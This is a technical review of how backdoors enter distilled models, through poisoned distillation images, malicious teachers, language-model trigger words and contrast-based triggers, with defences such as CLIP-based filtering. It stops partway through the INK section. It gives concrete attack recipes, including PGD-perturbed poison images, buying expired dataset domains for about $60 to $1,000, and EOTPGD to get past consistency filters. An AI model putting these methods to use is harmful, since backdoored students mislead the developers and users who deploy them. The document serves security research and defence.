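# Backdoors in distilled models that enter through the distillation data or through feature matching

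## How distillation works and where an attacker can enter

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to behave like a large one, the teacher. The inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher form the distillation set. Developers use distillation because large models need more memory and computing power than a phone or a cheap server has. Many download the teacher from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and some collect the distillation set from the web. Either source can introduce a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave as an attacker chose when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

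### Soft labels, temperature and the loss

An image classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Ordinary training rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a high probability, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave the method its name, argued that this spread is useful information. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and such ratios reflect how the model generalises. The student therefore trains on the teacher's full probability distribution, called its soft labels.

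The trouble is that the informative probabilities are minute. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and numbers so close to zero barely move the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a temperature, τ, before applying softmax:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/τ)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's logit for class i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all classes. If a teacher's logits are 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities at τ = 1 are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At τ = 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but at τ = 5 the student gets a usable signal about the two less likely classes.

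The standard loss, which Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write with α in place of λ, combines the labels in the data with the teacher's soft labels:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q(1)) + λ · τ² · KL(p(τ) ‖ q(τ))

- y is the label that the data gives for the input.
- q(τ) is the student's own distribution, which the same formula produces from the student's logits zᵢ.
- CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to y at temperature 1.
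- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when teacher and student agree exactly and grows as they diverge.
- λ, the distillation weight, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the teacher's share of the loss.

At λ = 1 the labels drop out altogether, which is bad news for an attacker who can tamper with labels and nothing else.

The factor τ² keeps the teacher's influence from fading as the temperature rises. Without it, the slope of the second term with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/τ. At high temperature, exp(x/τ) is close to 1 + x/τ, and if the logits of each model average to zero, the slope becomes roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(Nτ²), where N is the number of classes. The approximation also implies that, at a high enough temperature, distillation pushes the student to match all of the teacher's logits, including those of classes the teacher would never output.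 In principle, a teacher can therefore pass something on to the student without changing any of its visible answers.

Soft labels can teach a student network about a class that is missing from its training data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the distillation set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors came from one badly set number, the student's bias against answering "3". After the researchers corrected it, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, although it had learned about them only through the soft labels of other digits.

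### What the student copies

Researchers usually sort distillation methods by the part of the teacher that the student has to match. In response-based distillation, as *Integrating Knowledge Distillation Methods* (2026) describes it, the student matches only the final outputs; the loss above is the classic case. In feature-based distillation, the student also matches the teacher's intermediate activations, the numbers that its inner layers produce. Because the student's layers often differ in size from the teacher's, a small transformation first brings the two sets of activations to the same shape, and the loss then penalises the distance between them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the best-performing methods are now feature-based. Relation-based distillation matches similarities between examples instead,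 so if the teacher represents two images as close to each other, the student should as well.

Distillation is more complicated for language models because they output a sequence of words. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) distinguishes two methods for machine translation. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position in the sentence. Sequence-level distillation aims to match the teacher's distribution over complete sentences. There are too many possible sentences to consider them all, so Kim and Rush replaced the distribution with the best translation found by searching the teacher's likely outputs. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, describes the resulting procedure, in which the teacher translates the training set and the student then trains on those translations as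 if they were ordinary data.

In Kim and Rush's German-to-English test, the single best sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Training on these sentences still worked, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. Training on teacher-written text remains common with today's language models because it requires only the ability to query the teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) ranks the options for language models by how much access they require, from text alone to logits to internal features. This ranking is also a rough guide to how much an attacker's teacher can pass to the student.

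Dataset distillation is a different technique from model distillation. It compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a case that shrinks 50,000 images to 100.

### Backdoors, and BadNets as the plain example

A backdoored classifier must score high on two standard measures. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly; if it is low, the user will reject the model. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target, meaning the label or behaviour the attacker wants. Wang and Zhao add a third condition, that a model without the backdoor should not respond to the trigger. If it does, the trigger is a pattern that fools classifiers in general, and the attacker has not implanted anything.

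*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a simple example of a backdoor planted through training data. The researchers copied MNIST images, lit one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and gave the altered copies a wrong label. They then trained a network on the original and altered images together, and repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and over 99.9% of images with the lit pixel got the target label.

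The researchers then tested traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a user who checked only clean images would have seen almost nothing wrong. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

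In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. When a second user kept the US detector's convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, the new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The damage survived retraining on clean data because the new detector had inherited those neurons. A distilled student normally starts from its own weights and copies its teacher's behaviour, so it does not inherit the teacher's neurons.

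### Why distillation looked like a cure

*Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (Yoshida and Fujino, 2020) proposed a defence based on that difference, in which the user distils a suspect model on clean, unlabelled data and keeps the student. The loss adds up disagreements between teacher and student over the inputs in the distillation set. A backdoored teacher gives abnormal outputs only on triggered inputs, so if the set contains none, the teacher never produces the behaviour that the student would have to copy. In the paper's experiments, the student performed about as well as a model that had never had a backdoor.

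Later tests mostly supported this for ordinary backdoors. *INK* (2023) found that four existing image attacks usually failed after distillation. De Muri and colleagues found the same for language models, in tests where the trigger words appeared in only about 1% of the distillation set's instructions.

People also had a reason to think distillation was safe when the data was poisoned but the teacher was clean. Suppose an attacker adds images of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The cross-entropy term pulls the student towards the false label. But a clean teacher hasn't learned to link yellow squares with speed limits, so it still classifies the images as stop signs, and the KL term pulls the student back. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual reason for presuming that a clean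 teacher makes distillation safe.

Both arguments follow from their premises, but the premises are weak. Clean data may already contain something that can serve as a trigger. A clean teacher can misclassify an image that an attacker has altered to cause that error. The suspect teacher may also have generated the distillation set, in which case there is little reason to call the set trusted.

Another assumption, less often stated, is that a backdoor doesn't affect the teacher's answers to clean inputs. Hinton and colleagues left 3s out of the student's training data and found that soft labels on other digits still taught the student about them. This doesn't refute the assumption, because a 3 shares curves and strokes with other digits, while a trigger such as a white square in a corner may share nothing with a clean photograph. Wang and Zhao suspect that whether the backdoor affects clean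 answers depends on how the attacker trains the teacher. They think a large learning rate separates the backdoor from the model's normal task and leaves no trace for the student to learn, while gentle fine-tuning lets the two mix.

### The surrogate-student route

The best-known attacks simulate distillation while training the teacher, so that the backdoor survives when a real student is distilled. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced ADBA, which trains the teacher alongside a surrogate student that imitates it, and adjusts the trigger during training so that the surrogate learns the backdoor too. Its average ASR on students of several designs was 95.92% on MNIST and 94.79% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) later applied the idea to language models. *Taught Well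 Learned Ill*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), introduced SCAR, in which the backdoor is inactive in the teacher and becomes active in students through distillation. An inner loop trains the surrogate to match the current teacher on clean data. An outer loop then changes the teacher so that it classifies triggered images correctly while the surrogate gets them wrong, which requires estimating how each change in the teacher would alter the surrogate after training. On CIFAR-10 the teacher's ASR was 1.5%, low enough to pass for clean, while its students' ASR ranged from 77% to 99.9% across response-, feature- and relation-based distillation. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the students' ASR ranged from 53% to 92%. These results depend heavily on the trigger, which Chen and colleagues optimise beforehand to fool a clean teacher and a clean student. When they replaced it with a plain white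 patch, the students' ASR fell to about 1–2%. This fits Wang and Zhao's criticism that such triggers owe much of their success to fooling clean models.

### The other routes

Simulating a student takes a lot of compute, and an attacker can often avoid it. The table lists the alternatives by what the attacker has to control. "Labels" means the labels stored in the data. An attacker who controls the teacher controls the soft labels even without changing the stored labels.

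| Route | Teacher | Distillation inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored images in the distillation set | No | Some | Yes, for those images |
| A property that clean images already have | Yes | None | No |
| Words common in the distillation text | Yes | None, but the attacker must guess the dataset | No |
| Trigger words in a few prompts | Yes | A very small share | No |
| Text that the teacher writes | Yes | None; the teacher supplies the answers | No |
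| Synthetic images made with the teacher's help | Yes | None; the teacher shapes the images | No |
| Internal features that the student copies | Yes | None | No |

Only the attacker in the top row does not tamper with the teacher. Ma and colleagues assume this attacker can add images to a pool that the victim gathers from the web or outside suppliers, and can check how the clean teacher classifies each one. Every other attacker needs the victim to adopt a malicious teacher, and most need nothing more. *INK*, for example, assumes no access to the victim's data. Its backdoored teacher assigns wrong soft labels to clean images that the victim chose.

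De Muri and colleagues point out that people who distil language models tend to reuse a handful of public instruction sets, such as Alpaca, so an attacker can guess the likely datasets and prepare for them. The attack in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) requires slightly more. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades them word by word, and the attack works only if a few of the prompts contain an uncommon trigger word. The attacker can supply those prompts in companion data published with the teacher.

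A backdoor can enter through synthetic images because some users have no data, often for privacy reasons, and distil on inputs they generate with the teacher's help. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* examines what happens when that teacher has a backdoor. Yoshida and Fujino's defence doesn't help these users because it starts from clean data that the user already holds.

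## Poisoning the distillation images while the teacher stays clean

A developer can get the teacher from a trustworthy source and still collect the distillation images from strangers. Ma and colleagues found that an attacker can put a backdoor in the student by tampering with those images alone, while the teacher remains free of backdoors. The attack exploits the fact that a small, carefully computed change to an image can make an ordinary image classifier mislabel it.

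### Why a false label loses to a clean teacher

In the earlier example of stop signs with yellow squares, the false label trains the student to predict "speed limit", while the clean teacher trains it to predict "stop sign". Stop signs are the source class, whose images the attacker wants the student to get wrong, and "speed limit" is the target class.

At temperature 1 it is possible to work out exactly where this ends. Apart from a constant, the loss on one image is

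L = −Σᵢ [(1 − λ)·yᵢ + λ·pᵢ] · log qᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the class in the label and 0 for every other class, while p and q are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The numbers in the square brackets add up to 1 over all classes, and a sum of this form is smallest when the student's probabilities equal them. The ideal output for the student is therefore a weighted average of the label and the teacher's answer:

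q* = (1 − λ)·y + λ·p

Suppose the teacher gives the target a probability of 0.03 on an ordinary stop sign with a yellow square, and 0.95 on a stop sign that the attacker has altered to fool the teacher. The table shows the target's probability in the student's ideal output.

| λ | Ordinary image, false label | Manipulated image, false label | Manipulated image, honest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
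| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.975 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.127 | 0.955 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the teacher gives the remaining 0.97 to "stop sign", ordinary poisoning makes the target the student's top answer only when λ is below about 0.52. With the manipulated image, the teacher's prediction matches the label, so λ hardly matters.

The last column is for an attacker who can change an image but not its label. This attacker narrowly fails at λ = 0.5 and succeeds by a wide margin at 0.9. So, in theory, a user with trustworthy labels gets some protection by giving them at least half the weight. Doing so reduces accuracy somewhat. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, students distilled on clean data scored 0.74 at λ = 0.5 and 0.77 at λ = 1.

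Above temperature 1 there is no such simple formula, because the two parts of the loss use the student's logits at different temperatures, but the conflict is the same. A temperature of 5 makes both the teacher's and the student's answers look much less confident, so a student that matches the teacher at temperature 5 also matches its confidence at temperature 1.

Every poisoned image contains both the manipulation and the trigger, so the student could learn to associate either one with "speed limit". The attacker needs the student to associate the trigger with that label, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

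### Making the images

The attacker picks a source class, a target class and a trigger, which in these experiments is a small patch. They alter source-class images until the teacher classifies them as the target, add the patch, and put the images into the pool from which the victim builds the distillation set. The victim then distils as usual. Later, the attacker adds only the patch to a normal image and expects the student to output the target.

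For CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Ma and colleagues altered the images with adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to pixel values, which an algorithm computes from the classifier itself. They tried 15 algorithms. The most useful one for understanding the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, the documentation of a software library that Ma and colleagues cite, gives the formula for pushing an image away from its correct label. To push it towards a target t instead, one reverses the sign of the step:

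xₙ₊₁ = Π[xₙ − α · sign(∇ℓ(f(xₙ), t))]

The gradient ∇ℓ shows how a change in each pixel would affect the teacher's loss for the target. Every pixel moves by a small step α in the direction that lowers this loss. Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than a fixed limit ε from its original value. After repeated steps, the teacher often assigns the target a very high probability, while a person still recognises a stop sign in the image.

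For the larger photographs of a ten-class ImageNet subset, the researchers used BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. They gradually shifted the request from the source class to the target, producing a series of in-between images. At some point in the series, the teacher's prediction changes from the source class to the target. Unlike a perturbed image, an in-between image contains visible features of the target. This matters for defences because a person who checks the image may not find the label "target" absurd.

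Using altered images to make a model learn a trigger is an older idea. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) wanted poisoned images whose labels looked right to a human. Adding the trigger to images of the target class barely worked. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes exceeded 50% ASR, because the network could already recognise the images without relying on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise, either with adversarial perturbations or by blending them towards another class with a generative network. With perturbations, 75 images were enough for over 50% ASR on half of the classes.

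Turner and colleagues' perturbations push images of the target class *away* from the target. A clean teacher would then tend to predict a class other than the label, so the recipe should do badly at a high λ. Ma and colleagues instead push images from the source class towards the target, so the teacher predicts the target class. But by Turner and colleagues' explanation, the student should then ignore the trigger, because the perturbation is already enough to predict the label. In the results below, students still learn the trigger patch. A plausible reason is that the patch is identical in every poisoned image, whereas the perturbation varies from image to image and is tailored to the finished teacher. A student that has just started training may not respond to the perturbation.

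### What happened on CIFAR

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the teacher and the student both used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional design, and the temperature was 5. The test images contained the patch but no perturbation. The clean teacher should classify nearly all of them correctly, so a high ASR has to come from something the student learned. The table shows some of the algorithms.

| Poison images | Accuracy, λ = 0.5 | ASR, λ = 0.5 | Accuracy, λ = 1 | ASR, λ = 1 |
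|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| PGD with a limit on total change (L2) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| One Pixel | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| RFGSM (a random start, then gradient steps) | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pixle (rearranges pixels) | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
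| CW | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

PGD and its close relatives work almost perfectly, and the Carlini–Wagner method (CW) hardly works at all. This looks strange at first, because CW is a strong attack by the usual standard of fooling a classifier with the smallest possible change. But that standard is the problem. CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty:

g = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ − fₜ, −κ)

Here fₜ is the target's logit, the inner maximum is the largest logit of any other class, and κ sets how far ahead the target has to be. Kim's example sets κ to 0, so the penalty stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest of the others. After that, the algorithm can improve only by making the change smaller, so it produces images on which the teacher is nearly undecided. Two tied classes can each have a probability of at most 0.5, so at λ = 1 the student has little to learn from.

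That can't be the full explanation, because at λ = 0.5 the false label should still be enough to favor the false class. The images are probably also fragile. Adding a patch or rounding the pixel values can return an image on the boundary between two classes to its true class, and the attack then amounts to ordinary poisoning with a teacher that disagrees with the label. Ma and colleagues also observe that methods which limit the change to each pixel tend to do better than those which limit the total change or the number of changed pixels. CW limits the total change, but so does the L2 version of PGD, which still reached 0.91 and 0.81, so the teacher's confidence in the wrong class seems to matter more than how the change is measured.

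Ma and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and comparing PGD images with ordinary poisoning, which adds the patch and the false label but no perturbation. On CIFAR-100, the ASR of ordinary poisoning fell from over 80% to near zero as λ rose, while the ASR with PGD images stayed above 70% throughout. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. These results fit the weighted average and are the paper's best evidence that the backdoor reaches the student through the teacher's agreement with the false label.

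Shrinking the student weakens the backdoor only slightly. Narrowing the student's last convolutional layer in eight steps, from 11.17 million parameters to 3.01 million, lowered the attack success rate from over 95% to just above 90% at λ = 1, and from about 94% to 89% at λ = 0.5. Real distillation often compresses models far more, so the result may not hold for very small students.

### How much poison, and how solid the numbers are

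Ma and colleagues describe the attack in their abstract as effective at a poisoning rate of 10%. The rate is a share of one class, so the attack needs less poisoned data than the figure suggests. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 10% rate means 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset. With λ = 0.5, the ASR at that rate was about 75%, lower than the headline results of 0.99. It rose quickly until the poisoning rate reached about 60%, then levelled off above 95%. The 0.99 results come from the default rate of 100%, which means one poisoned image for every image in the source class. For CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, a tenth of the dataset.

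There are reasons for caution about the details. Each dataset had only one pair of source class and target, and results can differ a lot between pairs. In another poisoning study, *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) reached 88% ASR in their main CIFAR-10 test with one learning method, but only about 65% for some other targets. The spread that Ma and colleagues report for each perturbation algorithm comes from the last 30 epochs of training, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary across repeated experiments. Only the test of poisoning rates used several random seeds (five). RFGSM's jump from 0.07 to 1.00 between two values of λ may well be an accident of a particular run.

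The students also had fairly low accuracy. Turner and colleagues' ordinary networks scored 87% on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random crops and flips during training) and 92% with it. Ma and colleagues' clean students scored 74% to 77%, and the ones in the test of student size scored only about 62%. Oddly, students trained on PGD poison were four or five points more accurate than the clean ones. The gap between 0.03 and 0.99 ASR is far too large for any of this to explain, but it would be good to see the attack tested on a student accurate enough to deploy.

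The ImageNet results are harder to interpret and less reliable than the CIFAR results. Ma and colleagues used ResNet models and DeiT, a transformer for images, and report ASRs between 0.90 and 0.98. But DeiT students distilled on clean data already reached up to 0.39, so in the worst case the poison accounts for 50 to 60 percentage points. When only the patch was added to clean photographs of Chihuahuas, the rate was 0.02 to 0.19, so the high figures depend on the BigGAN alteration as well as the patch. If an attacker had to alter the photograph at test time too, the patch would not be a trigger in the usual sense, and a clean teacher would misclassify many of the same pictures.

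The attacker also needs access to the teacher. Queries are enough to check whether the teacher misclassifies an image, but PGD needs the gradients, and therefore the teacher's weights or a good imitation of them. This is no obstacle when the victim uses a popular public model. Against a private teacher, the attacker would have to use methods such as Pixle, which need only the model's outputs, but Pixle got 0.45 at best while cutting the student's accuracy to 0.61. Perturbations do sometimes transfer between models. Turner and colleagues computed theirs on a different architecture with different training images, and the attack got weaker but still worked. However, they only needed to make images harder to recognise, which is easier than making an unseen teacher predict one particular wrong class.

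### A similar attack that mostly failed

The closest comparison is semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and labels a large unlabelled set itself. An attacker who poisons the unlabelled images has to get the model to assign them the label the attacker wants, much as an attacker in distillation has to with the teacher.

An earlier attack, DeHiB, uses nearly the same procedure as Ma and colleagues. It perturbs images until a model classifies them as the target, then adds a trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against five semi-supervised methods, with 100 poisoned images. The ASR was about 1% for all five, but rose to between 11% and 36% when the attacker knew the victim's labelled images. Adding more poison didn't help, and the ASR was negligible even when 10% of the data was poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the failure to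 the heavy cropping, shifting and recolouring that these methods apply to their training images. These changes destroy the perturbation, so the model no longer assigns the target label and the trigger is paired with a mix of different labels.

Small patches also worked poorly, because a random crop often removes them. In a test with ordinary supervised training, a patch on correctly labelled images reached 83.4% ASR without strong augmentation and 0.0% with it. Turner and colleagues had the same problem with a trigger in one corner and solved it by putting the trigger in all four corners.

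*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) reports much better results with perturbed images. Its attack reached an average ASR of up to 96.9% against FixMatch, one of the five methods that defeated DeHiB. But the attack starts from images of the target class, perturbs them without aiming at any particular label, and uses the four-corner trigger. The model could therefore give many of the images the target label by classifying them correctly. Shejwalkar and colleagues' own successful attack also starts from images of the target class, and covers them with a faint grid that survives cropping. It exceeded 80% ASR in most of their tests with at most 0.2% of the training data poisoned.

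In distillation, the teacher is already trained and doesn't change, so an attacker can fit the perturbation to the model that will supply the soft labels, which was impossible for DeHiB. This probably accounts for much of the difference between 1% and 99%. But a user who augments every image before passing it to the teacher recreates some of the conditions under which DeHiB failed. It would be simple and worthwhile to test whether Ma and colleagues' perturbations survive this augmentation.

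### Getting images into someone else's dataset

These attacks work only if the attacker's images reach the victim. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can arrange this cheaply. Large image datasets are usually lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the registration of a listed domain lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images.

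For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, 0.08% of those in CC3M (3.3 million images) and 0.61% of those in FaceScrub, an older set of celebrity faces. People still download these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, logged the requests, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned CC3M or LAION-400M this way and found none, the closest match being a domain squatter who served advertisements.

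These shares are well below the 1% that Ma and colleagues needed for 75% ASR. One percent of LAION-400M is about four million images, some twenty times what $1,000 buys. But hardly anyone distils a ten-class image classifier on all of LAION-400M. A user who wants dog breeds will select pictures whose captions mention dogs, and an attacker can choose which domains to buy by the captions of the pictures they host. The attacker's share of a small, specialised selection could therefore be far higher than their share of the whole dataset. Ma and colleagues also varied the share and the absolute number of poisoned images together, so it is unclear which matters more for this attack.

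An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not their captions. This would hinder most poisoning attacks, but it hinders this one only slightly, because a manipulated image with an honest label still has a target probability of 0.855 at λ = 0.9 in the table of ideal outputs. The attacker can also look for addresses whose captions already name the target and put manipulated images of the source class there.

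As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets in their study adopted it, but three datasets released later did not. Hash checks also reject images that a website has merely resized or recompressed, and they don't detect an image that was already malicious when the maintainers first listed it.

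### Filtering the distillation set

Ma and colleagues suggest three defences but tested none of them. The first is consistency filtering, which drops images if the teacher's output changes under small transformations. The other two are clustering the teacher's features and screening for triggers. Other researchers have tried similar filters on poisoned image data, but not against this attack.

The DeHiB results are encouraging for consistency filtering, since ordinary augmentation broke most of those perturbations. However, an attacker who expects the filter can prepare by using EOTPGD, a variant of PGD that averages the gradient over random variation to find perturbations that survive image transformations. EOTPGD reached an attack success rate of 1.00 at both values of λ in Ma and colleagues' comparison, although no filter was used. BigGAN images should be even harder to catch with consistency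 filtering, because a crop or a blur doesn't remove plainly visible features.

Clustering looks less promising. The usual procedure, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes it, collects a network's internal activations for all images with the same label, compresses them to ten dimensions, splits them into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. But the algorithm always produces two groups, so without an extra safeguard it also flags the smaller group in every clean class. With Ma and colleagues' default amount of poisoned data, the target class would contain 5,000 genuine images and 5,000 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images would not be a minority.

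A related filter, Spectral Signatures, finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and removes the images furthest out along it. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a new attack with correct labels and a faint trigger. The filter caught 0% of the poisoned images and wrongly discarded 15% of the clean ones on CIFAR-10 and 19% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also concludes, more generally, that poison with plausible labels gets past simple label checks and plain spectral filters.

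Filtering the images with the *teacher's* features adds a problem specific to distillation. The attacker has optimised the images so that the teacher classifies them as the target class, and in its last layers they will probably lie among genuine images of that class. The filter in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) drops an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. A manipulated stop sign labelled "speed limit" could easily pass this filter if the features come from the teacher, whereas features from an unrelated model should place it among the stop signs, so that the filter drops it.

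Checking the data with a second model seems the better option, and studies of ordinary poisoning offer decent evidence for it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on just 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by how badly each label fitted. The set contained 100 BadNets-style images among 50,000. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned, enough for anyone inspecting them to notice a problem.

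*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a full defence on the same principle. It checks the training data against CLIP, a public model that matches images with text and can classify pictures without further training. The method flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability, or if the suspect model fits the image unusually well after five epochs, which suggests that the model is relying on a trigger. The defence then retrains the suspect model on the remaining images, makes it unlearn its answers on the flagged ones, and trains it to copy CLIP's answers for those instead, which is a form of distillation with CLIP as the teacher.

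With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the defence cut the ASR of BadNets from 93.8% to 0.0%. Turner and colleagues' attack uses correct labels, so CLIP has no label errors to detect, but the defence still cut its ASR from 98.4% to 0.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Two of the eight rival defences left the ASR of that attack at 89% or more. Xu and colleagues also report that the method still worked with a version of CLIP that was only 7.5% accurate.

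This check should easily catch Ma and colleagues' PGD images. They still look like the source class to anyone but the teacher, so CLIP's prediction should disagree with the label. Where there are no labels, a user can compare CLIP's prediction with the teacher's. Nobody has tested this, and it could fail if the perturbation also fools CLIP or if the attacker uses BigGAN images that CLIP also rates as plausible.

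Filtering out poisoned images can be fast, even for large collections. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cleaned a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Their filter measures how isolated an image is by comparing the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for those neighbours. Poisoned images were unusually isolated, and the filter found them accurately where detectors designed for ordinary classifiers could fail. But these attacks poison as little as 0.01% of the data. Five hundred images with the same patch and the same target could well be close neighbours of one another, which would make them harder for the filter to detect.

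Screening for triggers works best against a careless attacker, such as one who puts a bright square in the same corner of 500 pictures. But the trigger can be faint during training. Turner and colleagues used one that changed pixel values by 16 on the 0–255 scale in the training images, and used the full-strength version only at test time. Wherever the faint trigger had an attack success rate above 20%, the full-strength one raised it to nearly 100%.

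## Image variance as a trigger that clean data already contains

A user can distil only on a dataset they trust. This stops an attacker who edits the distillation set, and it keeps most backdoors in the teacher from reaching the student, since trusted images rarely contain the trigger. In *RSBA*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) chose high contrast as the trigger because even a trusted dataset would contain it. They later renamed the attack INK.

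### What happens to ordinary triggers

Liu and colleagues used clean data to distil teachers with two existing backdoors, WaNet and LIRA. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the image, and LIRA's adds a faint pattern optimised for each image. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, ran a similar test on ImageNet with four attacks, including Blend, which overlays a faint second picture, and Refool, which adds a fake reflection.

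| Backdoor | Dataset | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 2.9% |
| LIRA | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 1.4% |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% | 0.11% |
| Blend | ImageNet | 99.9% | 0.10% |
| Refool | ImageNet | 97.7% | 0.80% |
| WaNet | ImageNet | 99.98% | 0.09% |

A student guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would pick the target class 0.1% of the time. No measurable effect remains from three of the four ImageNet attacks.

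An artificial trigger can still survive distillation if the attacker fine-tunes the teacher with a low enough learning rate. When Wang and Zhao implanted their backdoor at a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher's ASR was 100% and its students' was about 4%. At 0.0001, the students' ASR reached 97% to 99%. But this requires control over the teacher's training, which the INK attacker doesn't have.

### Turning contrast into a rule

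The INK attacker can change either the labels or the images in part of the teacher's training data, but not both. They don't know the teacher's architecture and play no role in training it. The teacher's publisher may therefore be honest, for example a company that hired a dishonest firm to label its images.

The attacker first computes a number for every training image:

gⱼₖ = (1/c) · Σᵢ Pᵢⱼₖ

V = a/(hw − 1) · Σⱼₖ (gⱼₖ − ḡ)²

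Pᵢⱼₖ is the value of colour channel i at row j and column k, c is the number of channels, and h and w are the image's height and width. The first line converts the image to grayscale, and the second computes the variance of its pixels around their mean ḡ. The constant a, which Liu and colleagues set to 100, scales V equally for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A photograph of a ship in fog has a low V, and one of a black dog on snow has a high V.

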